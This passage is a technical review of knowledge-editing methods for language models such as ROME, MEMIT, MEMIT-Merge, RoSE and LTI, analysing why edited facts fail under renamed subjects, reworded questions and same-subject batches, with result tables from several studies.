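The second bracket is never less than 1, so if ε₁ + ε₂ is at least as large as ε₃, β_min is at least as large as β_max. Every name for Slovenia must then be more similar to k* than every unrelated key is. If even one unrelated key is closer to k* than "Republic of Slovenia" is, the two bounds cannot both be satisfied, whatever the length of v*.

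Incompatible bounds don't quite prove, however, that no edit could work. An edit that violates the lower bound must fail under the proof's assumptions, but one that violates the upper bound may still be harmless. The upper bound allows for the worst case, in which the change points exactly towards "Antarctica" and away from the unrelated subject's answer.

A stricter conclusion is possible for an unrelated subject with the same old answer, such as Croatia, because the edit shifts the same two words for both countries. Suppose "Europe" initially leads "Antarctica" by 3 for both countries, and the full planned change raises "Antarctica" relative to "Europe" by G. Suppose also that each prompt receives this change in proportion to its retrieval weight. If the weight is 0.3 for "Republic of Slovenia" and 0.2 for Croatia, the edit changes the answer for Slovenia when 0.3G > 3 and spares Croatia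 when 0.2G < 3, so any G between 10 and 15 works. If Croatia's weight is 0.35, no target value works, because G would have to be both above 10 and below about 8.6.

Even if a suitable range exists, ROME's optimization of v* is not designed to reach it. Yan and colleagues found that ROME's edits to Llama-2-7B made the layer's output vectors much longer, which helps with distant names but also increases the effect on unrelated keys.

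### The assumptions behind the bounds

The proof multiplies v* by the raw whitened similarity β, whereas ROME's update multiplies the planned change by the retrieval weight. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) also uses the retrieval weight to analyze how edits affect other facts. The difference matters when comparing subjects, because the same raw similarity can be a large fraction of k*·C⁻¹k* for one subject and a small fraction for another. The argument still holds when the retrieval weight replaces β and the planned change replaces v*, because the length of the change still cancels.

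The assumption of a single attention path is harder to repair. Cao and colleagues applied ROME to Llama-2-7B at layer 5, which leaves 26 layers between the edit and the output. The attention and MLP blocks in each of these layers can strengthen, weaken or redirect the change. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the direct path is probably the most important.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much each layer contributed to the new object's log-probability before and after successful edits. In both GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B, most of the increase came from attention, spread across many middle and late layers. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP layers also made a modest positive contribution. Attention and MLP layers together reduced the support for the original object. Although the study did not intervene on the layers to test their contributions, its estimates fit a model with many parallel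 and successive paths better than one with a single path.

The proof also treats the attention weight a as fixed, although a transformer computes it from the same vectors that the edit changes. A larger change at "Slovenia" could raise or lower that weight. The model also rescales vectors between layers, so doubling the planned change may not double its effect on the answer. The bounds therefore show why an edit needs similar keys for all of a subject's names and dissimilar keys for everything else, but they can't be used to calculate the exact similarity at which the edit will fail.

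### How far the keys move

To test whether real keys meet these requirements, Yan and colleagues examined 100 CounterFact facts in Llama-2-7B. They used GPT-4o mini to generate ten other ways to refer to each subject. They also put each subject's tokens in ten random orders, and placed 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt. For each variant, they measured the whitened similarity between its key and the original key, normalized so that the original scores 1, and compared the results with those for random keys.

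Renaming or shuffling a subject generally reduced the similarity to below 0.4, often to about the level of a random key. Some renamed subjects had a negative similarity, so the update would subtract part of the planned change. After the long text, similarities ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. In a two-dimensional plot of the keys for Slovenia, long contexts moved the keys only slightly. Some alternative names lay near the original and others far away, and the shuffled versions were well separated from it.

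The researchers searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for collisions. For each subject, they removed text that contained the subject, then found the ten positions whose keys had the highest whitened similarity to the subject's key. Many of these positions scored above 2,500. For Michael Jordan, the closest match was in a passage about Kobe Bryant, another basketball player. Editing a fact about Jordan could therefore also affect what the model writes about Bryant.

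These scores are not normalized, so they are not comparable to the values of 0.4 or 0.9 for renamed subjects. They also come from the most extreme matches in a very large search, so they show that collisions exist but not how often an ordinary prompt would cause one.

In a less selective sample, Hu and colleagues calculated the retrieval weight for every pair among 128 CounterFact subjects, in every layer of models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama families. Most weights were close to zero and a few were much larger. The weights were more concentrated around zero in larger models. Editing one subject therefore has little effect on most of the others.

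One exception is the weight between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, which was above 0.95 in the lowest layer of four models. It was 1.00 in GPT-J, where "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had a weight of 1.00. Hu and colleagues attribute these values to related meanings, since both men are native Russian speakers and both products are operating systems. But the names in each pair also end alike, and in the lowest layer a token's vector has passed through only one attention layer, so shared final tokens would explain the values at least as well. ROME edits higher layers, where the vector at the last token contains more information about the whole subject.

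### An adapter that changes only the keys

If distant keys cause the failures, bringing the keys closer together should fix them, even with the same target value. Yan and colleagues test this with an addition to the network called the Robust Edit Pathway (REP). It is a small adapter placed just before the edited matrix, and it replaces a key k with

k̂ = k + g(k) p(k)

Here p(k) is a learned correction and g(k) is a gate that controls whether the correction is applied at each token. During training, the gate can take any value between 0 and 1. At test time, it is fully open if its value exceeds a threshold (0.9 in the main tests) and closed otherwise.

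The researchers train the adapter for ten steps on keys from various names and contexts for the edited subject. They minimize

L = −|(k̂ / ‖k̂‖)·C⁻¹k*|

which rewards whitened similarity to the edit key. Dividing by the length of k̂ is necessary because the adapter otherwise lowered the loss simply by making the keys longer. The new object does not appear in the loss, so the adapter receives no direct training to produce "Antarctica". One odd feature is the absolute value, which rewards a strongly negative similarity as much as a strongly positive one.

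An earlier version of the paper gives separate results for variants used in training the adapter and variants held back. For each of 400 test facts, half of the renamed, shuffled and long-context prompts served for training and half did not. The held-back prompts still concern the same subjects, so they test new names for a known subject, not new subjects. The table gives success rates in per cent:

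| | Llama-2-7B, ROME | Llama-2-7B, ROME with REP | Mistral-7B, ROME | Mistral-7B, ROME with REP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 84.5 | 81.0 | 94.5 | 91.5 |
| Renamed, seen in training | 52.1 | 79.1 | 65.6 | 90.9 |
| Renamed, not seen | 55.7 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 83.9 |
| Shuffled, seen in training | 11.4 | 75.3 | 14.2 | 86.0 |
| Shuffled, not seen | 5.9 | 43.6 | 14.5 | 48.8 |
| Long context, seen in training | 74.6 | 78.6 | 86.7 | 88.4 |
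| Long context, not seen | 74.5 | 79.8 | 86.0 | 86.8 |
| Related facts unchanged | 96.5 | 91.7 | 94.2 | 91.1 |

(The starting points differ from those in the published version, where ROME succeeds on every edit prompt. But if one divides the Llama-2 results for the variants seen in training by 84.5%, the success rate on the edit prompt, one gets 62% for renamed subjects, 13% for shuffled ones and 88% after long contexts, close to the published rates.)

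The adapter brings renamed subjects almost to the level of the edit prompt if their names were in its training data. In Llama-2-7B, it closes 83% of the gap for these names and 56% for new ones. This is good evidence that a poor key causes many of the failures, because the adapter changes the key but not the edit's target value. The test isn't perfectly clean, since the altered key also changes the output of the old part of the matrix. Still, the adapter is trained only to make keys more similar to k*, and success rises as the theory predicts.

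The smaller gains on unseen variants suggest that the adapter partly learns individual names and orderings. For shuffled subjects in Mistral-7B, the gain falls from 71.8 points to 34.3. For renamed subjects, it falls only from 25.3 points to 18.1, so what the adapter learns carries over to other names for the same subject.

Bringing the keys together makes an edit more likely to change other facts. With the adapter, the share of related facts that stayed unchanged was 4.8 points lower in Llama-2-7B and 3.1 points lower in Mistral-7B. The published version reports a much larger drop, from 92.5% to 76.4%, for one combination, Qwen2-7B with EMMET, a relative of ROME that edits facts in batches. A higher gate threshold protects other facts better, but beyond a certain point it also leaves more of the subject's own variants uncorrected.

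The loss above pulls a subject's keys towards k* but does not push unrelated keys away, so only the gate protects unrelated keys. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) describes a projection network trained on edits, their paraphrases and irrelevant prompts to move paraphrases closer to the edit and irrelevant prompts further from it. This matches Yan and colleagues' two requirements more directly, although some paraphrases may still end up closer to a different edit than to their own.

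### Failures that distant keys do not explain

Long contexts reduce similarities to between 0.2 and 0.9, yet 90% of the edits still work. The theory requires the new object to keep a lead of ε₂ under every variant, which is stricter than the test, where the new object only has to come first.

Suppose "Europe" leads by 2.2 before the edit and "Antarctica" leads by 4.6 afterwards, a probability of 99% if only these two words compete. The full planned change therefore shifts the balance by 6.8. If the effect is proportional to the retrieval weight, a weight just above 2.2/6.8, or about a third, is enough to make "Antarctica" the top answer. Many keys could therefore be far from k* without the edit failing. This would also explain how ROME succeeds with about 61% of renamed subjects although their similarities are mostly below 0.4.

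But similarity alone predicts success only roughly. Renamed and shuffled subjects both mostly have similarities below 0.4, yet ROME succeeds almost five times as often with the renamed ones. Perhaps the renamed subjects are more often just above the necessary weight and the shuffled ones just below it. Comparing similarity and success for each prompt would test this.

Rewording the request is a more serious problem for the account. In the published results, the adapter raises success on reworded prompts only from 63.8% to 66.9%, so almost all the rewordings that fail without it still fail with it.

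This is because the words after the subject don't affect its key. A rewording that changes only those words already receives the same share of the planned change as the edit prompt, so an adapter has nothing to align.

The adapter's results give a rough estimate of how many of these failures are due to the key. It closed 56% to 83% of the gap for renamed subjects in Llama-2-7B. If it works about as well for rewordings, its 3.1-point gain there implies that distant keys account for roughly 4 to 6 of the 36 points by which reworded prompts fall short. The estimate combines results from two versions of the paper, but even if it is far off, distant keys would not explain most of the failures. In the remaining cases, the edited layer probably receives a suitable key and delivers the planned change, and something goes wrong afterwards.

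Some of the failures with renamed subjects may also occur because the model never connected the new name with the subject. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced the dataset from which Cao and colleagues took their 120 edits. In its own tests, accuracy on other names for the subject was at least 86.8% for every method and model. But these tests include only successful edits and questions that the model answered correctly before the edit, so they would usually exclude names that the model didn't recognize.

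Cao and colleagues chose their edits to balance two kinds of reasoning question, without selecting for names the model knew. Yan and colleagues required the model to know each fact before the edit, but only for the fact's own prompt, not for each of the ten names from GPT-4o mini. Part of the difference may come from scoring, since the 2023 tests accept any answer that mentions the new object within 20 tokens. Still, the gap between at least 86.8% and the 53% that Cao and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL suggests that unfamiliar names account for some of the failures.

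An unfamiliar name produces a distant key, so the theory still describes what happens at the edited layer. But if a model couldn't give the location of "Republic of Slovenia" before the edit, the edit isn't really the cause of its failure to answer "Antarctica" afterwards. Training the adapter on a list of names helps with both familiar and unfamiliar names, so the adapter doesn't distinguish these cases from the others.

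Yan and colleagues concede that a shuffled subject does not have the same meaning, and include it to show how keys respond to token order. It shows this well, but it is a doubtful test of robustness because the lower bound applies only to keys that represent the same subject. "Sloven" and "ia" in reverse order are not a name for Slovenia, and "Thomas Henry" and "Henry Thomas" may be two different people. An edit that treats such names as equivalent can violate the requirement to leave unrelated subjects alone.

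The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 66.4 percentage points on the robustness tests. In the earlier version, gains of that size appear only for shuffled names that the adapter had seen in training. Gains were 16 to 27 points for real alternative names and at most 5.3 points after long contexts. The results for real names are the better measure of how much improved keys help an edit.

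## Edits that hold as statements but fail as questions

A subject with several names has several keys, and an edit should affect all of them. Several facts about one subject create the opposite problem, because they have nearly the same key but need different values. Someone might want to change a model's information about John Smith's employer, nationality and sport together. The text up to "Smith" is identical in "John Smith's employer is" and "John Smith's sport is", so the edited matrix receives the same key both times and can return only one output.

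### Several values for one key

Suppose a MEMIT batch contains B facts with the same key k, and fact i calls for a planned change rᵢ. MEMIT's formula then reduces to

Δk = [Bq / (1 + Bq)] · (r₁ + … + r_B) / B, with q = k·C₀⁻¹k

The layer adds at most the average of the planned changes. With ten facts, each gets a tenth of its own change plus a tenth of each of the others. ROME makes its edits one after another, so the newest edit replaces the values that earlier edits stored for k.

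Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested MEMIT on 100 facts from Wikidata. They assigned all the facts to John Smith in one dataset and to 100 different people in another, with the same relations and objects. On the John Smith dataset, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with only two facts per batch and fell below 50% with ten. Batch size hardly mattered when the facts were about different people.

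Dong and colleagues also changed the distance between the keys by rewording the edits. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, "John Smith's [relation] is" gives the same key for every fact about John Smith. "The name of the [relation] of John Smith is" puts the relation before the name, so the keys are 10.5 apart on average, compared with about 26 for different people. More edits failed when the keys were closer together.

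CounterFact has only 1.1 records per subject, so it could hardly reveal interference between edits that share a subject. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) introduced S²RKE, a benchmark with 22,064 edits to 4,503 subjects, or 4.9 per subject. ROME, MEMIT and a MEMIT variant called PMET did much worse when the edits shared a subject. Fine-tuning and two other methods were much less affected, though they were also weaker to begin with. In sequences of edits, the first edit scored much lower if the last one concerned the same subject, as expected if new values override old ones.

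MEMIT-Merge, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, groups the facts by subject and finds one value for the whole group:

v* = argmin_v Σⱼ −log P_v[oⱼ | s, rⱼ]

This can work because a subject's vector normally carries many properties, from which later attention heads extract the one that the prompt asks for. At batch sizes where MEMIT succeeds about half the time, MEMIT-Merge succeeds more than 90% of the time. With all 100 facts in one batch, the success rates on the edit prompts, in per cent, were:

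| | MEMIT, different people | MEMIT, one person | MEMIT-Merge, one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 100 | 30 | 55 |
| GPT-J | 100 | 27 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99 | 38 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 99 | 31 | 67 |

Merging thus removes much of the conflict, but a single vector evidently can't carry 100 new facts reliably.

### Merged facts in a chat

Even when merging works on the edit prompts, the facts can be hard to retrieve with other prompts. In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) rewrote S²RKE's statements as questions and placed them inside chat instructions, such as a request for a short answer without explanation. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge's success rate was 99.2% on the original statements and 75.5% on the questions with instructions.

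One set of edits moved Imo State, which is in Nigeria, to Merthyr Tydfil in Wales. The same batch made Metz its capital and gave it a longitude of 17 and a latitude of 48. Asked in a chat where Imo State is, the edited model answered that it is in Poland's Silesian Voivodeship. (A latitude of 48 and a longitude of 17 is close to Bratislava, a few hundred kilometres from Silesia, so the merged coordinates may have influenced the answer. This is only a guess from one example.)

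Liu and colleagues explain such failures with two quantities. The tolerance radius R describes how much noise the target value survives:

R = the largest ρ for which P(the model gives o* when the value is v* + ξ) > 0.9, with ‖ξ‖ = ρ

Here ξ is random noise of length ρ. The researchers increased ρ in small steps, ran ten random trials at each step, and required the new object to have a probability of at least 0.9. The prompts had the same form as the original edit.

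The activation deviation D describes how far a new wording shifts the update's output. If k₀ is the key from the statement and k̃ the key from the question, then

D = ‖ΔWk̃ − ΔWk₀‖ = ‖ΔWδ‖, with δ = k̃ − k₀

Their hypothesis is that an edit carries over to the question only if D ≤ R. The average values were:

| | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| R, single edits | 92.9 | 10.2 |
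| R, merged edits | 23.3 | 1.7 |
| D, with the key covariance C | 26.1 | 2.6 |
| D, with the identity matrix in place of C | 17.4 | 2.2 |

For merged edits, D exceeds R in both Qwen and Llama. Replacing C with the identity matrix brings D below R only in Qwen.

However, equal lengths of R and D don't mean equal damage. For one edit key, the update's output is always a multiple of the same planned change. If φ(k) is the retrieval weight of a key k, then

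D = |φ(k₀) − φ(k̃)| · ‖v* − Wk*‖

The whole deviation therefore lies along the direction of the planned change, and a lower retrieval weight removes part of the edit. The noise used to measure R, by contrast, points in random directions. Vectors in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 numbers, so random noise of length 23.3 typically has a component of only about 0.4 along any given direction.

If the planned change has length 20 and a question's retrieval weight is 0, D is 20, which is less than 23.3, even though the question receives nothing from the edit. A more direct test would gradually reduce the planned change and record the fraction at which the new answer disappears. D also leaves out Wδ, the change the new wording causes in the old matrix's output.

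### Why a merged value tolerates less noise

Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller radius to conflict between the gradients of different facts. For two facts about the same subject with gradients g₁ and g₂, they calculate a conflict score of 1 − cos(g₁, g₂). Average scores were 0.92 to 0.96 in Qwen and 0.85 to 0.90 in Llama, so the gradients were nearly orthogonal. Each fact restricts the target value to a region, and a merged value has to lie where all the regions overlap. If the overlap is small, a little noise can push the value out of it.

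The scores support only part of this account. When two facts' gradients are orthogonal, a small step that helps one fact has almost no effect on the other. Facts in direct conflict would have a score close to 2. Unrelated gradients in thousands of dimensions are also usually close to orthogonal, so these scores aren't evidence of anything unusual about same-subject edits. The overlap of several regions can't be larger than any one of them, but how much smaller it is depends on their shapes.

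The length of the planned change may matter too. In GPT-J, Meng and colleagues limit MEMIT's change to the residual stream to three quarters of the original vector's length. If four facts need changes in orthogonal directions and share such a limit equally, each gets half the length available to a single edit. Each new object would then have a smaller lead, and less noise could reverse it. Repeating the measurements with different limits would show how much this contributes.

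### The covariance trap in two dimensions

The argument also depends on C⁻¹, which gives extra weight to directions in which keys rarely vary. If a question changes the key in those directions, the update can affect the question and the statement very differently. Liu and colleagues call this the covariance trap.

A two-dimensional example shows how it works. Let C = diag(4, 0.25), so that keys vary much more in the first component than in the second, and let k* = (2, 0.5). Then C⁻¹k* = (0.5, 2) and k*·C⁻¹k* = 2. For the test key (2, 0), k·C⁻¹k* = 1, so its retrieval weight is 1/2. With the identity matrix I in place of C, the weight would be 4/4.25, or 0.94. The table gives the results for this key and three others:

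| Test key | Cosine with k* | Retrieval weight with C | Retrieval weight with I |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| (2, −0.5) | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| (4, 0) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.88 |

The key (2, −0.5) has a cosine of 0.88 with the edit key but receives none of the planned change. Liu and colleagues found average cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 between the keys for statements, questions and instructions in Qwen, and concluded that the change in the key is minimal. Yan and colleagues found whitened similarities of 0.2 to 0.9 after long contexts, and mostly below 0.4 for renamed subjects. Both findings can be right despite seeming to conflict, because, as the example shows, a high raw cosine is compatible with almost any whitened similarity.

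The change in the key isn't really minimal, either. If two keys have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.88, the difference between them is 49% of that length. At a similarity of 0.92, it is 40%.

The two studies also used different models and changed the prompts in different ways. Long contexts are the closer comparison because, like most of Liu and colleagues' questions, they leave the subject's name unchanged. But Liu and colleagues did not report whitened similarities for their own keys, so the example shows only what could happen in Qwen.

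### When whitening helps

In the example, C makes the edit less robust only if the wording changes the key's second component. The key (1, 0.5) differs from k* only in the first component, where keys vary widely, and gets a higher weight with C than without it. Most changes of wording may be of this kind, because C comes from ordinary text, which contains many phrasings. Chat instructions could be an exception. Wikipedia articles lack the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so keys from a chat may differ from the edit key in directions that hardly vary in Wikipedia text. Estimating C from chat transcripts would test this.

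The derivation in the paper's appendix doesn't settle the matter, because one of its assumptions removes the effect it is meant to explain. For one edit key, the deviation is exactly

ΔWδ = (v* − Wk*) · (k*·C⁻¹δ) / (1 + k*·C⁻¹k*)

Liu and colleagues assume that k*·C⁻¹δ is close to zero, reasoning that changes of wording are unrelated to the fact's meaning. They use this to simplify part of the expression to C⁻¹δ, which can be very large. But k*·C⁻¹δ also determines D, so D would be close to zero as well. The key (4, 0) in the table meets the assumption exactly, and with C it receives the full change even though it is far from k*. A large C⁻¹δ therefore does no harm unless it also has a component along k*.

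The measurements are better evidence than the derivation. Removing C reduced D by a third in Qwen and by about 15% in Llama, so C does make the deviation larger, but by much less than the derivation suggests.

Replacing C with I changes both the shape and the overall strength of the constraint, so it may also change how strongly the edit takes hold, as changing the constant λ does in MEMIT. D alone can't separate these two changes, since an update that did nothing would have a D of zero. A fairer comparison would multiply I by a constant chosen to give the edit key the same retrieval weight as it had with C.

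### Other subjects without the covariance

C is in the formula to protect other facts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) proves that, if ordinary keys follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance C, ROME's update has the smallest total variance in its extra output among updates that return v* for k*. In the two-dimensional example, the average squared retrieval weight over ordinary keys is 0.50 with C and 0.89 with I in its place.

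Liu and colleagues argue that real models don't need this protection because the keys of different subjects are already nearly orthogonal. The average cosine between them was 0.04 in Qwen and about 0.11 in Llama. With the identity matrix and keys of equal length, another subject would receive about 4% of the edited subject's change in Qwen and 11% in Llama.

Averages don't show the difficult cases, though. In Qwen, the keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a cosine similarity of around 0.5. After an edit stating that Elon Musk released the iPhone 16, the model also credited Musk or Tesla with the iPhone 11. The same error occurred with MEMIT-Merge, which uses C, so removing C was not the only cause. Yan and colleagues' examples of collisions between different subjects also come from whitened keys.

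Specificity on S²RKE hardly changed without C, but the benchmark is an easy test of specificity. One of its edits moves the film *Double Xposure* from China to a Polish county, and a matching specificity prompt is about a person's citizenship. A film and a person are unlikely to have similar keys. Prompts about other films, or about products in the same series, would test specificity better.

Doing without C also has a practical advantage. The matrix that MEMIT inverts must have full rank, and the keys of a few edits can't provide this by themselves. According to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025), GPT-2 XL needs at least 6,400 independent keys in theory, but MEMIT in practice processes 44 million tokens, usually over tens of hours. Adding the identity matrix instead also makes the matrix invertible, and it requires no text.

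### What RoSE gains and costs

Liu and colleagues' own method, RoSE (Robust Same-subject Editing), replaces C with I and also changes how the target value is found. For each relation r, it averages the gradient over a set P_r of eight prompts in different linguistic forms:

g′_r = (1/|P_r|) Σ_p ∇L(p, o_r)

It then uses these averages to optimize one value for all the subject's relations. The researchers credit the two-level structure for much of the improvement. But if the optimizer only adds the averages, the result points in the same direction as one flat average over all the prompts, and the benefit would come from the additional wordings.

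The table gives the results on instructed questions in S²RKE, in per cent. "Paraphrase" refers to instructed versions of S²RKE's reworded prompts:

| | Efficacy | Paraphrase success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, unedited | 26.0 | 38.7 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 50.5 | 44.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.5 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RoSE | 86.7 | 63.8 | 63.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 22.4 | 41.2 | 65.3 |
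| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 35.9 | 44.4 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT-Merge | 75.1 | 58.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RoSE | 87.3 | 66.9 | 64.8 |

RoSE's efficacy is 11 to 12 points higher than MEMIT-Merge's, and its specificity is at most half a point lower. The unedited models already score around 40% on paraphrases, which makes the paraphrase results less impressive. On the original statements in Qwen, RoSE's efficacy is 98.9%, almost the same as MEMIT-Merge's.

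RoSE was also tested on facts from long conversations, using 893 questions about the speakers. Its overall F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, was 21.9% in Qwen and 24.5% in Llama, compared with 15.9% and 14.4% for MEMIT-Merge. It recalled some facts that MEMIT-Merge missed, such as that a speaker named Caroline had moved from Sweden. Still, scores this low mean that most of the information was missing from the answers.

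Removing either part of RoSE lowered its success rate, which is hard to reconcile with D ≤ R as a strict condition. In Qwen, the identity matrix alone reduces average D to 17.4, below the merged radius of 23.3. The additional prompts raise R to more than 27, above the original D of 26.1. Either change should therefore have been enough for the average edit, although D may still have exceeded R for individual edits.

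RoSE took 13.1 seconds to make a batch of four edits and used 22.1 GB of memory, compared with 15.0 seconds and 24.7 GB for MEMIT-Merge. Its main drawback is that it has to edit all the facts about a subject together. In Llama, its overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 sequential edits to 59.2% after 40.

### Single edits and facts learned by fine-tuning

If the account is right, single edits should still hold when the prompt is a question, since their radius in Qwen is 92.9. Liu and colleagues believe they do, because a value fitted to only one fact makes the model produce the new object almost every time the subject comes up. However, they did not report D for single edits.

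Other results agree only in part. In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) made single ROME edits to GPT-J and asked for the edited facts in rephrased questions. With edits at layer 5, which ROME normally uses in this model, the success rates were 92.5% and 79.7% for two sets of facts. At layer 20 they were 31.7% and 28.1%. The researchers suggest that the keys for different wordings diverge in higher layers. ROME also failed on more than a third of Yan and colleagues' reworded prompts, so even a single edit doesn't always carry over to new wordings.

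A failure on questions may also arise after the edited layer. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found a very similar gap without any locate-then-edit update. They fine-tuned two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of fictional countries. One copy saw the facts only as statements, and the other saw them in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both then learned new capitals from statements alone, and both completed "The capital of X is" correctly at least 99.5% of the time. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the statement-only model was correct 0% of the time and the other model 97.7%.

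Jang and colleagues then replaced single hidden states in the statement-only model. When they copied the state just before the answer from a statement into the list prompt, accuracy rose from 0% to 96.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. In this model, the subject's vector was evidently adequate, and the failure arose where the model was about to answer. Adding 30 tokens of unrelated text before the request did not change which forms worked, although it would have changed the subject's key.

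This evidence does not transfer directly to Liu and colleagues' edits. Fine-tuning doesn't store facts as a key-value pair in a chosen matrix, and the models Liu and colleagues edited had already been trained to follow instructions, so they are more like the model that saw five forms. The same kind of replacement could still separate the possible causes if v* were inserted directly at the subject's last token in a question that fails after a merged edit. If the new answer appears, the question's key caused the failure, and a smaller D should help. If the answer is still wrong, the target value itself doesn't work for questions, and no change to C can fix it.

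## Target vectors fitted too closely to the edit prompt

When ROME computes a target vector for the Space Needle, gradient descent can adjust all 1,600 of the vector's numbers in GPT-2 XL, or all 4,096 in GPT-J. The main term of the loss depends only on how probable "Paris" is after about 20 copies of the same sentence, each with a different prefix. Very different vectors can do equally well on this term. One might represent the tower's new location in a form that later layers can also use to work out the country, while another might only make "Paris" likely whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle.

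### What the loss restrains

Every prefixed copy of the edit prompt ends with "is located in the city of", so none of them tests how the vector affects answers to questions about the tower's height or architect.

The loss also penalizes changes to the predictions after "Space Needle is a". This penalty restrains the vector on a different prompt, but only for the next word after one short phrase, and its strength depends on a weighting factor. Meng and colleagues multiply the penalty by 100 in the ROME paper, but in the MEMIT paper they give a factor of only 0.0625 for ROME edits to GPT-J. With the smaller factor, raising the probability of "Paris" after "Space Needle is a" from 1% to 30% adds about 0.05 to the loss, if the other words keep their relative probabilities. Giving "Paris" a probability of 95% instead of 100% on the edit prompt adds about the same amount.

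ROME stops early only when the loss falls to 0.05, so it may keep strengthening the new answer until its probability is about 95% or more. Weight decay discourages large changes to the vector. MEMIT also caps the length of the change at 75% of the original vector's length in GPT-J and 30% in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. These limits affect the length of the change, but they don't favour a direction that leaves the subject's other facts unchanged.

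### The new answer in the wrong places

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how often edited models wrongly answer with the new object. Their benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 edits that insert false facts. If an edit makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, the tests include questions to which "Steve Jobs" is a wrong answer, such as which university the founder of Microsoft attended, when Microsoft was founded and who founded Amazon. One test puts a sentence stating the new fact about Microsoft directly before the question about Amazon.

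Before editing, GPT-J gave the new object an average probability of 0.27% on two-step questions like the one about the founder's university. This rose to 41.03% after ROME edits and 25.80% after MEMIT edits. For example, one edit changed the location of Bhamdoun, a town in Lebanon, to Portugal. When prompted for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is located, GPT-J then output "Portugal" instead of "Lisbon" with either method.

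The table shows the percentage of prompts on which GPT-J found the new object more probable than the correct answer. LTI is a remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose:

| | Unedited | ROME | ROME with LTI | MEMIT | MEMIT with LTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step question | 5.8 | 65.1 | 30.2 | 49.5 | 38.6 |
| Same subject, different relation | 19.7 | 93.2 | 71.6 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| Same relation, different subject | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 17.2 |
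| Different subject, after the new fact | 35.2 | 67.4 | 50.3 | 60.7 | 51.4 |

ROME and MEMIT have little effect on other subjects because those subjects' keys have low retrieval weights, whatever the target value is. Fine-tuning doesn't limit its effect this way, and it put the new object first on 90% of prompts about other subjects. When the prompt also states the new fact, the edited subject appears in the context again, and attention can copy information from its vector. Even the unedited model often preferred the new object on such prompts, so the edit accounts for only part of the 67.4%.

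Zhang and colleagues call the problem editing overfit. They attribute it to training a direct link from one prompt to one answer with very few examples. To test this, they tried several common remedies for overfitting. Editing many facts at once with MEMIT hardly helped, since each fact still had only a few examples. Replacing the prefixed copies with five prefixed paraphrases improved performance on rewordings but made all the other results worse. Extra wordings of one request evidently don't stop the new answer from spreading to other requests, and may even make it spread more.

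Adding five other facts about the same subject to the optimization, such as Microsoft's headquarters being in Redmond, did improve results on all four tests in the table. The added facts resembled the test prompts about the same subject, so the improvement on those prompts is unsurprising. The improvement on two-step questions is better evidence that the original loss lacked a necessary constraint.

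### Imitating a model that has read the new fact

LTI, short for Learn the Inference, starts from the observation that an unedited model can often use a new fact if the prompt states it. The method puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" before the edit prompt and records how the unedited model processes it. It then looks for a target value that makes the edited model respond in the same way without the added sentence. The loss is

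L = λL_subject + βL_output + αL_new

L_subject compares the subject's vector in the two runs at a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J). L_output compares the models' predictions at the end of the prompt. L_new is ROME's usual loss term for the new answer.

The subject term constrains the vector much more than a single answer's probability does, because it applies to the whole hidden state. The output term, L_output, is smallest when the new answer is as probable as it would be if the model had just read the fact, whereas ROME pushes that probability towards 1.

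When GPT-J answered two-step questions, adding LTI to ROME reduced the average probability of the new object from 41.03% to 11.12%. It did not raise the average probability of the correct answer, which was 17.96% with ROME alone and 17.17% with LTI. That probability was 5.20% before editing, so both methods transferred some of the new knowledge. The probability of the old answer rose from 3.65% to 6.43%, which accounts for only a small part of the new object's decrease.

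Zhang and colleagues argue that overfitting suppresses correct answers, but removing most of the probability of "Steve Jobs" did not make the right university more likely, as it should have if "Steve Jobs" had merely been crowding it out. The lower overfitting rates in the table therefore mostly reflect the drop in the probability of "Steve Jobs", not better reasoning.

LTI also makes edits somewhat less robust to rewording. In GPT-J, adding LTI lowered paraphrase success from 99.3% to 96.3% with ROME and from 95.2% to 91.0% with MEMIT. LTI helped less in Llama-2-7B, where adding it to ROME reduced the new object's probability on two-step questions from 21.7% to 15.6%.

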